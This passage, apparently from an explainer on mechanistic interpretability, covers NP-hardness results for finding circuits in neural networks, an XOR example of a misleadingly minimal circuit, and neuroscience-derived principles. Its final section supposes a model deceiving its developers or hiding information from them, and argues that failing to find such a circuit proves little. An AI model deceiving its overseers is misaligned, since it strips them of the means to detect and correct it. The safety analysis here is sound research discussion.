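
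They proved that this problem is NP-hard. A fast method that worked in every case would also solve a huge range of other problems with no known fast solution, and computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists. A method is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

The proof starts from a known hard problem, which is to find k people at a party who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues turn the party into a network with one neuron for each person and one for each pair who know each other, plus an input and an output. They set the weights so that the smallest possible working circuit has

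k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons, and such a circuit exists only if the party contains the group. For a group of three, it would have three neurons for pairs, three for people, and the input and output, which makes eight. Anyone who could always find such circuits quickly could therefore always find such groups quickly. A party of 1,000 people contains about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible groups of 20, so checking them all is out of the question.

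*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by the same three researchers, extends the analysis to many related problems. The difficulty remains even in shallow networks, and no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also hard. However, finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another is easy, because researchers can check each neuron separately. This may help explain why both neuroscientists and AI researchers have found many selective neurons but few complete circuits.

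Requiring a circuit to work on every possible input makes the problem harder still. A researcher can check a circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on all inputs requires ruling out every exception, and a network that takes 100 binary values has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on familiar data can fail on other data.

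They also identified an easier goal, which they call a quasi-minimal circuit. It produces the right output and contains at least one neuron whose removal is known to break it, but it may contain many unnecessary neurons. Suppose a researcher lists a million neurons in order, knowing that the circuit works if all of them are kept but not if all are removed. The researcher tests the first half of the list, then keeps halving the range in which the result changes from failure to success. After about 20 tests, the researcher finds a neuron that makes the circuit work when added to those before it on the list.

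Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how a circuit can look minimal without being so. Their example has six components with these outputs:

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 | x₁ |
| 3 | x₁ |
| 4 | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| 5 | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| 6 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1. Components 2 and 3 cancel each other out, as do 4 and 5, so the network's output always equals that of component 1, which is x₂. A circuit of components 1, 2 and 3 gives the right answer, and removing any one of them breaks it. A researcher who removed one component at a time would therefore stop at this circuit, although component 1 is enough by itself. Components 2 and 4 also form a working circuit, which doesn't include component 1.

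These results do not show that networks lack separable parts, because the hard cases in the proof do contain circuits, which are difficult to find. The proofs also concern the worst case. Checking whether two logic circuits always behave identically is hard in the worst case too, yet engineers routinely use software to do it for real designs. Trained networks might also have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. A researcher may not need the smallest circuit, and some versions of the problem can be translated into a form that existing software often solves well in practice.

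Tests of published circuits have given mixed results. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined six circuits. The ones researchers had built into a model by hand met strict standards, but the ones discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. Hadad and colleagues have since found circuits in image networks that provably match the whole network's output across a continuous range of inputs, to within a chosen tolerance. They also found that circuits that had passed tests only on sample inputs could fail when those inputs changed slightly. The networks they studied were far smaller than a modern language model.

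The hardness results do not suggest that circuits are easier to find in brains than in artificial networks either. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) found that finding circuits in models of biological networks remains hard even with a complete map and the ability to observe and alter everything.

### What neuroscience can teach AI researchers

Neuroscientists' mistakes may be more useful to AI researchers than a general comparison with brains. Hu and colleagues draw five principles from both fields. Suppose researchers notice that a neuron in a language model is active during questions about medicine, and they suspect that it makes the model add a safety warning. The principles would guide them as follows:

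1. Treat the choice of part as a hypothesis. The researchers should check whether a group of neurons accounts for the warnings better than this one does.
2. Distinguish the information a network contains from the information it uses. They should alter the neuron's activity and see whether the warnings change.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does. The neuron might detect medicine, or it might detect danger of any kind. A question about repairing a live electrical socket would help to tell these apart.
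4. Work out how the parts depend on one another. The researchers should find out what activates the neuron and which later parts respond to it.
5. Look for what stays the same across models and tasks, then reconsider the original choice of part. If another model produces warnings in the same steps but with different neurons, the steps are a better basis for a general explanation.

Hu and colleagues add that the measurement method affects all of these conclusions. For example, researchers often copy activations from one prompt into another to see what changes, but the result can depend on how they altered the prompt and scored the output.

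Researchers can return to any of the principles as they learn more. The second principle is especially important for language models, because Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that models encode some properties of language that their task does not require. Applying the principles would have exposed many of the errors that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe. But they don't specify how much evidence is enough, or how many failures should convince researchers that a network has no useful parts.

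### How much explanation does safety require?

Some safety measures need very little decomposition. Developers can train a probe on labelled examples to detect requests for help with a known kind of crime, even if they don't know how the model works. To make a model more honest, they may need only a direction that changes its honesty, along with tests for side effects. To find out why a model gave one harmful answer, they need to trace what happened on that prompt, but not explain everything else the model can do.

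Removing a dangerous ability is harder, because another part of the model may take over. Adolfi and colleagues define a necessary circuit as a set of neurons that overlaps with every circuit capable of producing the behaviour, so ablating it disables all of them. They proved that finding a small necessary circuit is hard. Developers can instead remove the parts they know about and then try to restore the ability by other means, but failing to restore it would not prove that it was gone.

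The most ambitious use of an explanation is to show that a model will never behave dangerously, for example by deceiving its developers in an untested situation. That requires knowledge of the whole model or a proof that covers every relevant input, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about edge cases is strongest here. A partial explanation could still reveal a danger. If researchers found a circuit that hid information from developers, they would have good reason to act even if they could not explain the rest of the model. But failing to find such a circuit would not show that the model had none, because it might be in a part they did not yet understand.
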